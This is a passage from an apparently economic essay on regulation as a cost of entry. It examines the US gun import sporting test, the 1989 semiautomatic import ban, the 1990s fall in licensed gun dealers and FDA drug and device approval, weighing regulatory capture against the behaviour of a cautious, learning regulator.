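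American manufacturers responded within months. The treasurer of Imperial Metal Products, a New York company that sold about 50,000 small-calibre pistols a year, expected sales to approach 200,000 because the law affected only imports. In May 1969 the *New York Times* reported that domestic manufacturers, and companies assembling pistols from foreign parts, were defeating the ban. It predicted that they would soon make about 500,000 cheap pistols a year, up from roughly 75,000 before the restriction.

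Handgun imports in the first half of 1967 suggest a normal level of about 700,000 a year. If the forecast was right, the extra 425,000 pistols a year would have replaced more than half of that. They would have replaced only about two-thirds of the handguns that entered in the first half of 1968 alone, but importers were stockpiling that year. Guns that passed the sporting test could also still come in, so the ban may have reduced the supply of cheap pistols for a while, but by much less than the number of guns it stopped at the border.

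Mostly new companies filled the gap. Tom Diaz's *The American Gun Industry* describes how they sprang up to make "Saturday night specials", a common name for small, cheap and badly made handguns. The business centred on Southern California, whose makers became known as the Ring of Fire companies. Many of the firms that gained most from the sporting test could not have lobbied for it, because they did not yet exist. The established makers in New England had obtained protection from foreign pistols but then faced new competitors in California.

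Diaz is a critic of the gun industry, but his account of how the law affected safety draws on a study by Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician. Wintemute found that Ring of Fire handguns were 3.4 times as likely to be involved in a crime as handguns from other major manufacturers. American companies were therefore supplying the kind of gun that Congress had tried to keep away from criminals. The ratio does not prove that cheap pistols cause crime, since people who intend to commit a robbery may prefer a cheap gun.

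National crime figures are of little use for judging the import test. Newhard reports that homicides rose by half, from 13,800 in 1968 to 20,710 in 1974, but they might have risen further without the Act. The Act also changed the rules on mail-order sales and on who could buy a gun, so the total does not isolate the effect of the import provisions. The strongest safety objection to the sporting test is that it left equally dangerous domestic substitutes on sale.

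The test did not close the American market either. According to Diaz, imports exceeded exports by about a million guns a year in the 1990s, and roughly half of those were handguns. Foreign companies had also bought several old American manufacturers and kept their names.

### The ban of 1989

The sporting test let the executive branch block gun imports without asking Congress. In January 1989 a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton, California. That March President George H. W. Bush's administration suspended imports of about 25 brands of semiautomatic weapons (guns that reload themselves and fire one shot per trigger pull), saying they might fail the test. In April it added 24 models, bringing the suspension to about 80 percent of semiautomatic imports. It later made the ban permanent for 43 foreign models.

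Similar American rifles stayed on sale. The ban covered the Belgian FN FAL and the German HK91, for example, but not Springfield's M1A, an American semiautomatic that fires the same ammunition. Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady conceded to a House subcommittee that 17 American makes had the same characteristics as the barred weapons. The administration accepted that domestic manufacturers would easily replace the barred imports. The *Los Angeles Times*, which wanted stricter gun control, wrote that Bush was offering "only protectionism in the arms business".

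American firms benefited. Retail gun sales had fallen by 30 percent between 1982 and 1987, but in July 1989 the *New York Times* reported that small and medium-sized gunmakers were selling semiautomatics as fast as they could make them. The German company Heckler & Koch said it had lost a fifth of its business. Many customers were buying in case the government banned American rifles next, so the missing imports were not the only cause of the boom.

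Newhard counts this ban too as protectionist in intention, but he offers no evidence that American gunmakers asked for it. He reports a request only from William Bennett, Bush's director of drug policy, on behalf of police chiefs. The difference in treatment also has a legal reason. The 1968 Act let the Treasury refuse imports that were not suitable for sport but gave it no equivalent power over guns made at home, so a wider ban would have needed a new law. Bush declined to seek one, and called his policy an "accommodation between the police and the sporting interest". That suggests he wanted to reassure frightened voters without angering American gun owners, whether or not the ban helped American manufacturers.

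As with the rules on cheap pistols, the ban's safety benefit was uncertain because a buyer who could not get an HK91 could get an American M1A instead. Senator Joe Biden argued at the time that if the barred rifles were too dangerous for civilians, so were the American ones. There was little safety reason to bar the imports if the American rifles were acceptable.

Foreign gunmakers also avoided the import restrictions by manufacturing in the United States. Newhard lists American plants belonging to Beretta, FN Herstal, SIG Sauer, Heckler & Koch and Glock, and compares them to the car factories that Japanese companies built to avoid import quotas. Diaz likewise says that foreign companies set up American subsidiaries to evade the restrictions. This is plausible, but the import test was not the only reason to build. By Newhard's own account, Beretta came to Maryland after winning an Army pistol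 contract that required American production. For a company that could afford a factory, the import test was a fixed cost of entry. A small foreign maker with few American sales was less likely to recover that cost.

### The import test in 2026

The sporting test remains in force for complete guns. The Congressional Research Service's *ATF's Proposed Rules for Firearms Imports* (2026) lists features that ATF treats as signs of a non-sporting firearm, including folding stocks, threaded barrels and high-capacity magazines. To stop companies from evading the test by shipping a gun in pieces, another provision bars anyone from assembling imported parts into a semiautomatic rifle or a shotgun identical to one that the test excludes.

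ATF is now relaxing its import rules for "dual-use" parts, its term for parts that fit both sporting and non-sporting guns. From 2005 it allowed imports of dual-use barrels only for assembling guns that could themselves be imported, and it refused permits for barrels taken from guns barred from import. It withdrew that policy in June 2025. In May 2026 it proposed to write the change into its regulations and extend it to frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun's firing mechanism. An importer would need only to identify a sporting gun that the part fits. A standard AR-15 or AK receiver would qualify, but the receiver of a Lahti anti-tank rifle would not. The rule was still a proposal when the Congressional Research Service described it in August 2026.

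Under the proposal, a company could use an imported part in a non-sporting gun as long as the finished gun complied with other federal law. The Congressional Research Service notes that no federal agency would monitor how the recipient used the part. The change would expose some American manufacturers to more foreign competition, while others would get cheaper components.

Some of the pressure for the change came from private interests. The law firm Wiley reports in *ATF Moves to Ease Import Restrictions on Dual Use Frames* (2026) that it "advised and advocated on behalf of clients" on the revision, but does not name them. ATF counts 1,666 licensed importers and 21,499 licensed manufacturers that might benefit. It admits that an unknown number of domestic manufacturers could lose business. Because its licence applications do not show which products a company makes, it has asked the public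 whether any American companies make only frames, receivers or barrels.

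## Licence fees and conditions: the fall in US gun dealers

The Gun Control Act's dealer licence applies to everyone who sells guns as a business, unlike the sporting test for imports. When the federal government raised the fee and added paperwork in 1993 and 1994, the number of licensed dealers fell by 35 percent in two and a half years. Gun shops had asked for many of these changes, and most of the dealers who left probably sold from home.

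### The ten-dollar licence

From 1968 to 1993 a dealer's licence cost $10 a year. ATF had 45 days to decide on an application, and it had to approve anyone who was at least 21, could legally own a gun and had premises from which they intended to do business. It interviewed or visited fewer than one applicant in ten, and in 1990 it was found to have issued licences to two dogs.

A licence holder could buy guns from wholesalers in any state, at wholesale prices. *More Gun Dealers Than Gas Stations* (Sugarmann, 1992), a study for the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, cites a pistol that sold for $265 in shops and $172 to licence holders. The $93 saving would have paid for nine years of licence fees. The number of licensed dealers and pawnbrokers rose from 149,242 in 1975 to 258,607 in 1992, according to *Federal Firearms Licensees* (GAO, 1996), a report by the audit office of Congress.

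In 1992, ATF surveyed a random sample of dealers (Operation Snapshot) and found that 74 percent worked from home. Forty-six percent had sold no guns in the previous twelve months, a figure that includes dealers ATF could not find, and another 34 percent had sold ten or fewer.

The trade called shop owners "stocking dealers" and home dealers "kitchen-table dealers", though some shop owners preferred "basement bandits". Home dealers had few overheads, and some advertised any gun at the wholesale price plus a $25 fee, which brought the $265 pistol down to $197. Bill Bridgewater, who owned a gun shop in North Carolina and ran the National Alliance of Stocking Gun Dealers, told Sugarmann that he did not see home dealers as a threat to his business. He complained instead that they ignored state and local law and gave the whole trade a bad name. He said ATF had licensed nearly 6,300 dealers in his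 state, while the state had licensed only 370. Sugarmann was sceptical of shop owners who denied the threat, and wrote that home dealers could undersell them and hurt them financially.

### Four changes in twenty months

In January 1993 ATF began telephoning every new applicant. In 43 high-crime areas, it also inspected dealers renewing their licences if it had not visited them in the previous three years. That fiscal year ATF refused only 396 applications, while applicants withdrew or abandoned 9,744. According to ATF, many did so because of the telephone calls.

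In August President Clinton told ATF to check applicants more thoroughly. In February 1994 ATF began sending out a longer application form, on which applicants had to supply fingerprints, a photograph, a diagram of their premises and a description of their security system. ATF's staff also stopped correcting incomplete forms by telephone and instead posted them back, returning about 80 percent of applications. After many complaints, ATF dropped the diagram and the security description in July 1995.

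Congress raised the fee in November 1993 to $200 for the first three years and $90 for each three-year renewal, so existing dealers paid less than half as much as new ones. The fee was also higher per gun for small sellers. Spread over three years, $200 is about 13 cents a gun for a shop that sells 500 guns a year, and about $11 a gun for a home dealer who sells six. Someone who held a licence only to buy himself an occasional cheap gun now had little reason to renew it.

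Finally, in September 1994, Congress required applicants to certify that their business would comply with state and local law. The requirement most affected home dealers, because many cities do not allow businesses in residential areas. Detroit gave home dealers 30 days to move to a commercial address or give up their licences. ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) reports that the number of licensees in Detroit fell from 468 in 1992 to 92 in 1996, and in San Francisco from 155 in 1993 to 10 in 1996.

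ATF's five districts did not apply the zoning condition uniformly. Two withheld a licence until the applicant had settled every local problem, while the other three generally overlooked zoning rules that local authorities did not enforce themselves. In March 1996 ATF told all its offices to take the more lenient approach.

### Who gave up their licences

The number of licensed dealers and pawnbrokers peaked at 260,703 in April 1993 and fell to 168,395 by September 1995, according to GAO. It fell in every state, with declines ranging from 23 percent in Montana to 45 percent in Hawaii.

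ATF formally forced out very few of these dealers. It revoked 35 licences in fiscal 1995. Dealers surrendered 7,593 in fiscal 1994 and 1995 together, usually after an inspector had found a violation and offered them the chance to hand in the licence rather than have it revoked. These surrenders made up only about 8 percent of the fall. Most of the dealers who left let their licences expire, and few newcomers replaced them. ATF issued 41,545 new licences of all types in fiscal 1993 and 7,777 in fiscal 1995.

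GAO telephoned a random sample of people whose licences had expired between October 1994 and March 1995, and reached 56 of 80. It estimated that 57 percent of these former licensees would name the fee or another federal requirement as a reason for not renewing, and that 79 percent had at least one other reason, such as poor profits or forgetting. Only two of the 56 had sold 100 or more guns a year. The sample is small, and GAO warned that it had introduced the survey as a study of ATF, which may have prompted people to mention federal rules. The open-ended question probably also led people to omit some reasons. The survey is good evidence that most of those who left sold very few guns, but it cannot show how many would have stayed if the rules had not changed.

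The decline continued after GAO's report. Licences of all types, including those for manufacturers and collectors, fell from 284,117 in 1992 to 103,942 in 1999. ATF's *Decline in the Number of Federal Firearms Licenses* (2008) puts the total at about 109,000 in 2007 and attributes only 1 percent of the fall since 1993 to revocations and refused renewals. The number of ordinary dealers, excluding pawnbrokers, fell from 245,628 in January 1994 to 63,881 in April 2002, according to the Violence Policy Center's *No Deal*. The center counted 56,577 in 2016.

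The reforms appear to have removed some licensees who sold guns, as well as those who never did. This inference comes from multiplying the results of ATF's original Snapshot survey and its 1998 repeat by the number of licences.

| | 1992 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed dealers | 248,155 | 83,272 |
| Had sold no gun in the past year | 46% | 31% |
| Had sold at least one (implied number) | 134,000 | 57,000 |
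| Worked from home | 74% | 56% |
| Worked from commercial premises (implied number) | 65,000 | 37,000 |

These numbers are rough because the survey percentages could be off by about five points either way, and the 1998 figures include pawnbrokers, whom the 1992 survey left out. Still, nearly half of the fall appears to have been among dealers who had sold at least one gun in the past year. The number of dealers in commercial premises also fell, by about 40 percent, though not all of these were gun shops; in 1998 they included funeral homes and auto-parts stores.

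### What the shop owners asked for

The case for calling the reforms protectionist rests mainly on letters that Bridgewater's Alliance sent to Congress in May 1993. The House Judiciary Committee printed them in *Federal Firearms Licensing* (1994), the record of its June 1993 hearing. The Alliance said it represented about 16,000 independent gun shops. It wanted every applicant to supply fingerprints, photographs, copies of all state and local permits, and a zoning inspector's statement that a gun business could operate at the address. It also wanted ATF to stop licensing hobbyists, and proposed a fee of $350 to $500. Charles Schumer, the New York congressman who chaired the hearing, cited these letters as evidence that legitimate dealers agreed with him.

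The NRA's lawyer, Richard Gardiner, accepted fingerprints and photographs but objected to making compliance with local law a condition of a federal licence. He thought $50 a year was a fair fee, and wrote that "using licensing fees to drive out the smaller dealers is entirely inappropriate". When Schumer quoted the Alliance to him, he replied that it existed to protect "the rights of a business", whereas the NRA protected consumers.

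The shops got most of the conditions they wanted, but not the fee. Under the new law a dealer paid $290 for the first six years, compared with $300 under the NRA's proposal. Congress probably did not set out to protect gun shops, since it chose a fee that opponents of high fees had already called fair.

There is also little evidence that the Alliance caused the changes it did get. It was commenting on a bill that Senator Paul Simon of Illinois had already introduced, which included a $750 fee and a fingerprint requirement. Gun-control groups wanted tighter licensing too. ATF had started its new inspections in January, before the Alliance wrote its letters, and trade groups told GAO that ATF gave them no chance to comment on the longer form. Carpenter and Moss require industry action that plausibly caused a shift in policy. The Alliance's action is well documented, but the policy would probably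 have changed without it.

ATF also did not show the sign of capture that Carpenter suggests looking for, a move away from the agency's statute. Since 1986 federal law had reserved dealer licences for people who sell guns regularly for "livelihood and profit". ATF agreed with this reading in a 1988 letter but refused later that year to write it into its licensing rules. When it began to put pressure on inactive dealers in 1993, it was belatedly enforcing the law.

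GAO found no evidence that ATF had sought to reduce the number of dealers to any target, and quoted an internal memo saying that ATF's mission was "not to put federal firearms licensees out of business". I think this finding is narrow, because an agency could set out to remove a whole class of seller without having a number in mind. ATF expected its policy to reduce the number of dealers, and Schumer had said openly that he wanted "no more kitchen table or car seat dealers".

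The zoning condition fits the protectionist reading best. Federal law allowed a genuine gun business to operate from a home. An ATF official told an angry shop owner at a 1992 trade show that he could not revoke a dealer's licence just because the dealer had no shop. A city ban on home businesses shuts down careful and careless home dealers alike. But Detroit's ordinance covered home businesses in general. Gun shops had asked the federal government to take account of this ordinance, which many home dealers were ignoring, and had not obtained a special rule against their rivals.

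### Were the home dealers dangerous?

Bridgewater argued that home dealers were the main source of guns for criminals. He gave the example of a small Davis pistol that cost a dealer about $60 and sold for about $70 in a shop, but for $250 or more on the street. If he was right, the higher fee would do little to deter traffickers, since two illegal sales would more than cover it. It was much more likely to deter hobbyists. Requiring fingerprints makes more sense as a safety measure, because some traffickers had obtained licences or guns using false details.

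The evidence from guns that police recovered and traced is mixed. A Detroit study from 1989 and 1990, described by the Violence Policy Center, found 32 dealers with five or more traced guns each. Ten worked from home, and they had sold 41 percent of the guns. Home dealers had more traced guns each than shops did, but shops still supplied more than half.

*Federal Legislation and Gun Markets* (2002) examined US dealers who were active in the summer of 1994. Those who later dropped out had sold about a third of the guns traced to the group since 1990, so their departure could have made it harder for criminals to get guns. Gun crime did fall sharply in the same years. But the study could not establish that guns sold by the dealers who dropped out were more likely to be used in crime than other dealers' guns, and they did not reach criminals any faster.

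In 1998, 1.2 percent of dealers accounted for 57 percent of the guns traced to current dealers, and about 86 percent of dealers had no traces. ATF cautions that a trace does not prove wrongdoing, and a busy shop will have more of them. Even so, inspecting the thousand or so dealers with the most traces looks like a better way to find traffickers than raising licence fees for everyone.

ATF responds that it could not inspect licensees properly while it had to oversee 284,000 of them. That is a reasonable argument for reducing the number, but the share inspected did not rise at first. ATF inspected 9.5 percent of licensees in fiscal 1993 and 9.3 percent in fiscal 1995, because it carried out fewer inspections as the number of licensees fell.

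### Fewer licences, but how much less competition?

Two trade groups told GAO that losing dealers could weaken competition. But the president of one of them, the National Association of Federally Licensed Firearms Dealers, also said that small dealers had never competed with successful shops, so their departure would not affect prices.

There are no reliable data on shop prices to show whether shops increased their margins. Wholesale gun prices rose about as fast as those of other consumer goods in the late 1990s, but they do not include shops' margins. Sales of new guns fell from nearly 8 million in 1993 to about 4.5 million a year, but this may not be because there were fewer dealers. Many people had probably brought purchases forward to 1993 to get ahead of new gun laws, and 4.5 million was roughly the normal level of the mid to late 1980s. ATF concluded that the reforms had no noticeable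 effect on law-abiding buyers' access to guns, although it was judging its own policy.

The 1992 Snapshot survey puts an upper limit on the sales the shops could have gained. About 84,000 dealers sold between one and ten guns that year, so together they sold at most about 840,000, and probably far fewer, while Americans were buying more than four million new guns a year. The four-fifths of dealers who sold ten guns or fewer therefore had at most about a fifth of the market, unless they were selling many guns without recording them, as Bridgewater claimed.

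Even a small seller can hold prices down. A customer who knew a home dealer who would order any gun for a $25 charge could use the offer to bargain with a shop, even if he rarely placed an order. One such dealer might be enough to hold down prices in a town, and many remained. According to Everytown Research's *Firearms Dealers and Their Impact*, more than half of licensees were still at residential addresses in 2022.

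The number of licences is therefore a poor measure of competition. A town could lose a hundred licensees who never sold a gun and its shops would face the same competition, but if it lost the one home dealer who sold at wholesale plus $25, its gun buyers might pay more.

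## Proof before sale: drug approval as a cost of entry

A drug company has to test a new medicine for years at its own expense before the FDA will let it sell it, whereas a new gun dealer in 1994 paid $200 and waited for ATF to check an application form. Large drug companies get through the FDA's review faster than small ones. Many economists have taken that as a sign of capture, though an honest and cautious regulator might also favour established companies because it knows more about them.

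### How a medicine reaches the market

A company first tests a new molecule on animals. If the molecule looks safe enough, the company asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work in patients, and at what dose. Phase III trials involve many more patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then sends all its results to the FDA in a new drug application, along with details of how it will make the drug. FDA reviewers decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims and whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

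The FDA seldom rejects a drug permanently. It calls the drug "not approvable", and the company can submit more data. After approving a drug, the agency can still demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether rules like those for drug approval would suit AI models. They point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait but leave most of that cost in place.

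Generic drugs have had a much shorter path to approval since 1984. The maker of a generic must show that its product contains the same active ingredient as the original and delivers it into the blood at about the same rate and in the same amount. A small study in healthy volunteers is usually enough, provided the company can get samples of the original to compare. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that more generics entered the market and prices fell after the government lowered barriers to generics in 2017. It estimates that consumers gained more from the extra competition than they lost from weaker incentives to invent new drugs.

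### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), the company had checked only the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could then start selling the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180 days.

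The second law began as an attack on drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee opened hearings into expensive new drugs of doubtful value. A drug company's former medical director told the senators that the trouble with drug makers was that "they market so many of their failures". In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have acted on these complaints without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, but its maker had given it to some American doctors as an experimental drug. *Certified Safe* counts 17 resulting abnormal births in the United States.

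The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Only the control over trials dealt directly with how thalidomide had reached American patients. The effectiveness requirement addressed Kefauver's earlier complaint that patients were paying for drugs that did not work. Kefauver was trying to reduce the industry's profits, so the law's origins are hard to reconcile with capture, whatever large companies later gained from it.

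### Why the same tests cost a small company more

The cost of a trial depends mainly on how many patients it needs, not on how much of the drug the company later sells. The 1962 law made this fixed cost much larger. By 1976 a new drug cost about $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to an article published by the Cato Institute. Development then took most of a decade, up from a couple of years.

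The company also has to pay before it earns anything. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on trials eight years before their first sale. The first pays from the profits on its existing drugs, and its shareholders expect a return of 8 percent a year. The second has no other products, so its investors want 15 percent. To cover its trials, the first company must earn $185 million and the second $306 million. A one-year delay adds about $15 million to the amount the first company must earn and $46 million to the amount for the second.

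Delay can also use up the life of a patent, which runs from the date of filing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) describes this problem for medical devices in Europe, where the law does not restore the time lost to safety assessment. American law restores part of the lost time for drugs. Companies may avoid fields where approval is slow. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found one fewer drug in development, on average, in disease categories where FDA reviews had taken three months longer. But some diseases may be harder to treat and their drugs harder to review, so the delays may not have caused the whole difference.

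A small company can avoid much of the burden by licensing its molecule to a large one, which then pays for the trials and applies to the FDA. Approval rules may therefore leave small companies free to invent drugs but make it hard for them to sell those drugs independently. The large company can also bargain for a lower price because it knows the inventor cannot easily pay for the trials alone.

### New drugs before and after 1962

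Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of this fall was due to the law, Peltzman modeled the pre-1962 market. He assumed that companies aimed for a total number of drugs that depended on how many prescriptions pharmacies sold and how much people spent on doctors. In the model, companies closed about two-thirds of the gap between that target and the number of drugs already developed each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number averaged 25 fewer, and Peltzman attributed the entire fall to the law.

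He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. This estimate left out any injuries the law prevented, which he treated in a separate study.

Peltzman's model uses only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and the model attributes that fall to market conditions, then predicts a recovery that did not happen. If chemists were running out of easy discoveries, or if thalidomide had made companies more careful, the model would wrongly attribute the missing recovery to the law. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, make the more modest claim that regulation was a major factor in the rising cost and risk of developing drugs.

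A comparison with Britain, where companies could draw on the same science, supports Peltzman. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971. The law therefore probably caused a large part of the fall, though not necessarily all of it. His estimate of what patients lost is less secure, since it depends on what the missing drugs would have been worth.

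*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) ranked companies by research spending to show which ones stopped innovating, and used British trends to isolate the effect of the FDA. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest apparently benefited overall, because they sold more as competition weakened. Grabowski and Vernon also found that innovation was becoming concentrated in large multinational companies.

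The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern. In earlier work with Ann Bartel, Thomas had called workplace-safety rules "predation". But his drug study measures who gained from the law, not who asked for it, and a large fixed cost would produce the same result even if every drug company had opposed the law.

### A cautious regulator who learns

The FDA also approves large companies' applications faster, which fixed costs do not explain. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) showed mathematically that large companies can get faster approval even when no company has any political influence.

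In his model, the regulator cares about its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation for good, since a recall only confirms the mistake. Patients who want the drug make delay costly too. During the trials the regulator sees some people come to harm, partly because of the drug's true danger and partly by chance, so its estimate of the danger improves with time. It approves the drug when

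estimated danger < benefit of approval − value of waiting for more evidence

Waiting has value because new evidence might prevent a decision that the regulator cannot reverse. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would omit this value, which is highest when the regulator knows least. The regulator therefore almost never approves a drug immediately, even if it is not averse to risk.

Companies differ in how carefully they develop and make drugs, and the regulator learns about a company from each application. Its uncertainty about a new drug after t years of trials is

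uncertainty = 1 / (1/v + t/n)

where v is the uncertainty at the start and n is the amount of chance variation in the results. Suppose that n is 1, and that differences between drugs and differences between companies each contribute 1 to v. A newcomer then starts with a v of 2. A company with nine approved drugs has already shown the regulator most of what there is to learn about its standards. This reduces the company's contribution to 0.1, and v to 1.1. To bring the uncertainty down to 0.5, the newcomer needs 18 months of trials and the familiar company about 13.

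If two drugs produce identical trial results, a familiar company can win approval before an unknown one, even if the regulator knows the familiar company's safety record is slightly worse than average. This happens only if the record is not too bad and the decision comes early, because the company's history matters less as trial evidence accumulates.

The first company to treat a disease also has an advantage in the model, because Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a drug stop pressing the regulator for another. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug helps half of those who take it. Approving the first drug helps 50,000 people. The second helps only 25,000 more, and the third 12,500. Even if the second drug worked for 60 percent of patients, it would help only 30,000 who still lacked a treatment, so the regulator would feel less pressure to approve it quickly.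 A much better drug can overcome this disadvantage. If the first drug helped 10 percent of patients and the second 90 percent, the second would help 81,000 more.

Carpenter defends the assumption with the history of AIDS drugs. Activists protested at the FDA to demand access to a new drug, but at the New York Stock Exchange to object to the price of an existing one, AZT. AZT's maker then cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

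Large companies benefit from both effects because they submit more applications and can afford to enter new fields early. They can also survive a long review that would bankrupt a start-up. Carpenter does not claim that this rules out capture. In the model, a company with political influence gains even more from being first.

### Testing the model against capture

If familiarity explains why large companies win approval faster, their advantage should shrink among companies that have submitted the same number of drugs. If capture explains it, lobbying should also affect approval speed.

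Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including drugs the agency never approved, which earlier academic studies had left out. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15 percent of those from small ones. The number of earlier applications and the effects of mergers accounted for 30 to 55 percent of the large companies' advantage. Adding patient pressure and the order in which drugs reached the market raised the explained share to as much as 70 percent.

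The other results are mostly evidence against capture. Foreign companies got approval about two months sooner than American ones, although US law bars them from contributing directly to American election campaigns. Older companies waited longer than younger ones. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the analysis accounted for the number of earlier applications.

The lobbying test is weak, however, because Carpenter and colleagues applied the only spending figures available, from 1997 and 1998, to the whole period. The number of past applications is also an ambiguous measure. A company that has applied thirty times may have taught the FDA about its standards, but it has probably also learned how to write a good application and got to know the reviewers. The study also does not cover drugs that companies abandoned before applying, although trials traditionally took up more than half the time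 to market. Capture could operate at that stage without affecting review times.

The advantage of being first has better support. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. Drugs that came later to a disease took longer to get approval, by 3.6 months for each standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order. The delay varied by disease but not by company, as one would expect if the pressure came from patients. The delay grew after the 1962 law.

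Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company with a new kind of device spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval than those that followed. The delay cost at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. This may be because the first applicant has to teach the FDA how to judge that kind of device, which helps later applicants. A regulator's learning can therefore help newcomers as well as established companies, depending on what it learns about.

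Faster approval for large drug companies is therefore poor evidence of capture, since a neutral regulator would produce much of the same advantage. The advantage still reduces competition, and shielding the FDA from lobbyists would not remove it.

### What approval gives in return

Approval can also help an unknown company sell its product. Suppose a hospital would pay $100 for a drug that works, and believes that 80 percent of a famous company's drugs work but only 30 percent of an unknown company's. Without approval, it would offer the famous company $80 and the unknown one $30. If it believes that 95 percent of approved drugs work, whoever makes them, it would offer either company $95 for an approved drug. The famous company gains $15 a sale and the unknown company $65, but the unknown company is better off only if it can sell enough to pay for its trials. *Approval Regulation and the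 Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models how approval affects buyers' initial trust in a product.

Grennan and Town (2015) measured the trade-off in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* by comparing medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing. Testing raised the fixed cost of entry and delayed new devices, but it gave buyers valuable information. An earlier version of the paper estimated that without any test results the risk would shut down the market, as in Akerlof's model. American requirements were close to the best level, and more testing before sale could have raised the benefit to Europeans by 20 percent.

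Requiring approval also keeps some harmful drugs from patients. Thalidomide injured thousands of children in countries that allowed its sale. If the requirement had blocked a similar drug, Peltzman's count of missing drugs would have included it as a loss. Only an estimate of the drug's effects on patients would have shown the benefit of blocking it.

### When the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

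The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. New Class III devices generally need clinical trials, Class II devices need less demanding tests, and most Class I devices need no approval before sale. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of device that the FDA moved into a lower class with types whose class did not change. Rogers found more innovation in the types that moved, especially by smaller and less experienced companies, as well as more entry and lower prices for medical procedures. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase.

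Rogers gave larger-sounding numbers for an earlier draft in a brief for the Cato Institute. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, in his comments on *Regulating the Innovators*, converted the results into absolute numbers, which show how rare new devices were at the start. For moves from Class III to Class II, the two accounts compare as follows:

| Outcome | Cato Institute | Fiedler |
|---|---|---|
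| Patents | Up 200 percent | 15 more a year, from 8 |
| New devices | Tenfold rise in entry by new firms | 2.3 more a year, from 0.5; about 30 percent from new entrants |
| Prices of procedures | Down 40 percent in one hospital system | Little changed |
| Injuries and malfunctions | Some rates rose | Mixed and imprecise |

New entrants therefore added about 0.7 devices a year to each type, a real improvement in a market where several years could pass without a new device. The effect on prices is less certain.

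The Cato brief reports that injuries and malfunctions fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I, and credits the threat of lawsuits. The improvement was greatest among large companies, because a small one can escape most of the damages by going bankrupt. Lawsuits therefore deter small companies least, and those are the companies that the lighter rules attracted.

These findings are strong evidence that the FDA had been regulating some familiar devices too strictly, but they do not show that it could safely drop trials for new drugs. The agency relaxed its rules for types of device that doctors had already used for years, such as contact lenses and hospital beds, and no doctor has that kind of experience with a new drug.

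### Lowering the burden of proof

The biggest recent proposal concerns biosimilars. These are close copies of biologics, which are medicines made from living cells. A biosimilar cannot use the simple approval path for generics, because living cells never produce exactly the same molecule twice. A submission to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health policy, cites an estimate that developing one can cost $300 million and take nine years. According to the submission, companies were developing only 12 biosimilars for the 118 biologics due to lose patent protection over the following decade.

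In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop asking most biosimilar makers for a comparative efficacy trial, which tests whether patients do as well on the copy as on the original. The agency argued that laboratory analysis can now detect differences that such a trial would miss. It estimated that a trial costs $24 million on average and takes one to three years. That cost is less than a tenth of the $300 million estimate, so the time saved may matter more than the money.

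The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents makers of generics and biosimilars, supported the change. Some of its members had already paid for these trials and could have defended the trial requirement as a barrier to newcomers, as Viscusi thought large textile firms did with the cotton-dust standard. But they also plan to copy more biologics, and each time they will be entrants competing with the original maker.

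The FDA has relaxed other requirements too. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a common kind of biologic. In June it introduced vouchers that promise a review in one or two months to companies whose drugs serve "national priorities". The vouchers speed up the decision without changing the trials, and officials choose who gets them. A critic writing for the Cato Institute asks why the FDA would limit faster reviews to companies it favours. A small company could benefit greatly from a voucher, but the scheme gives every company a new reason to seek influence with the agency.

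Regulators can approve drugs faster without accepting weaker evidence. Since 2012 the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme has given companies advice from senior officials throughout development if early results suggest a large improvement over existing treatments. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), by the technology think tank ITIF, describes a study that found the programme brought drugs to market sooner without making them less safe. Deadlines have worked less well. According to *Harvard Magazine*, Carpenter found that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems. Advice also helps companies new to the FDA more than a deadline does, because a deadline does not make up for their inexperience.

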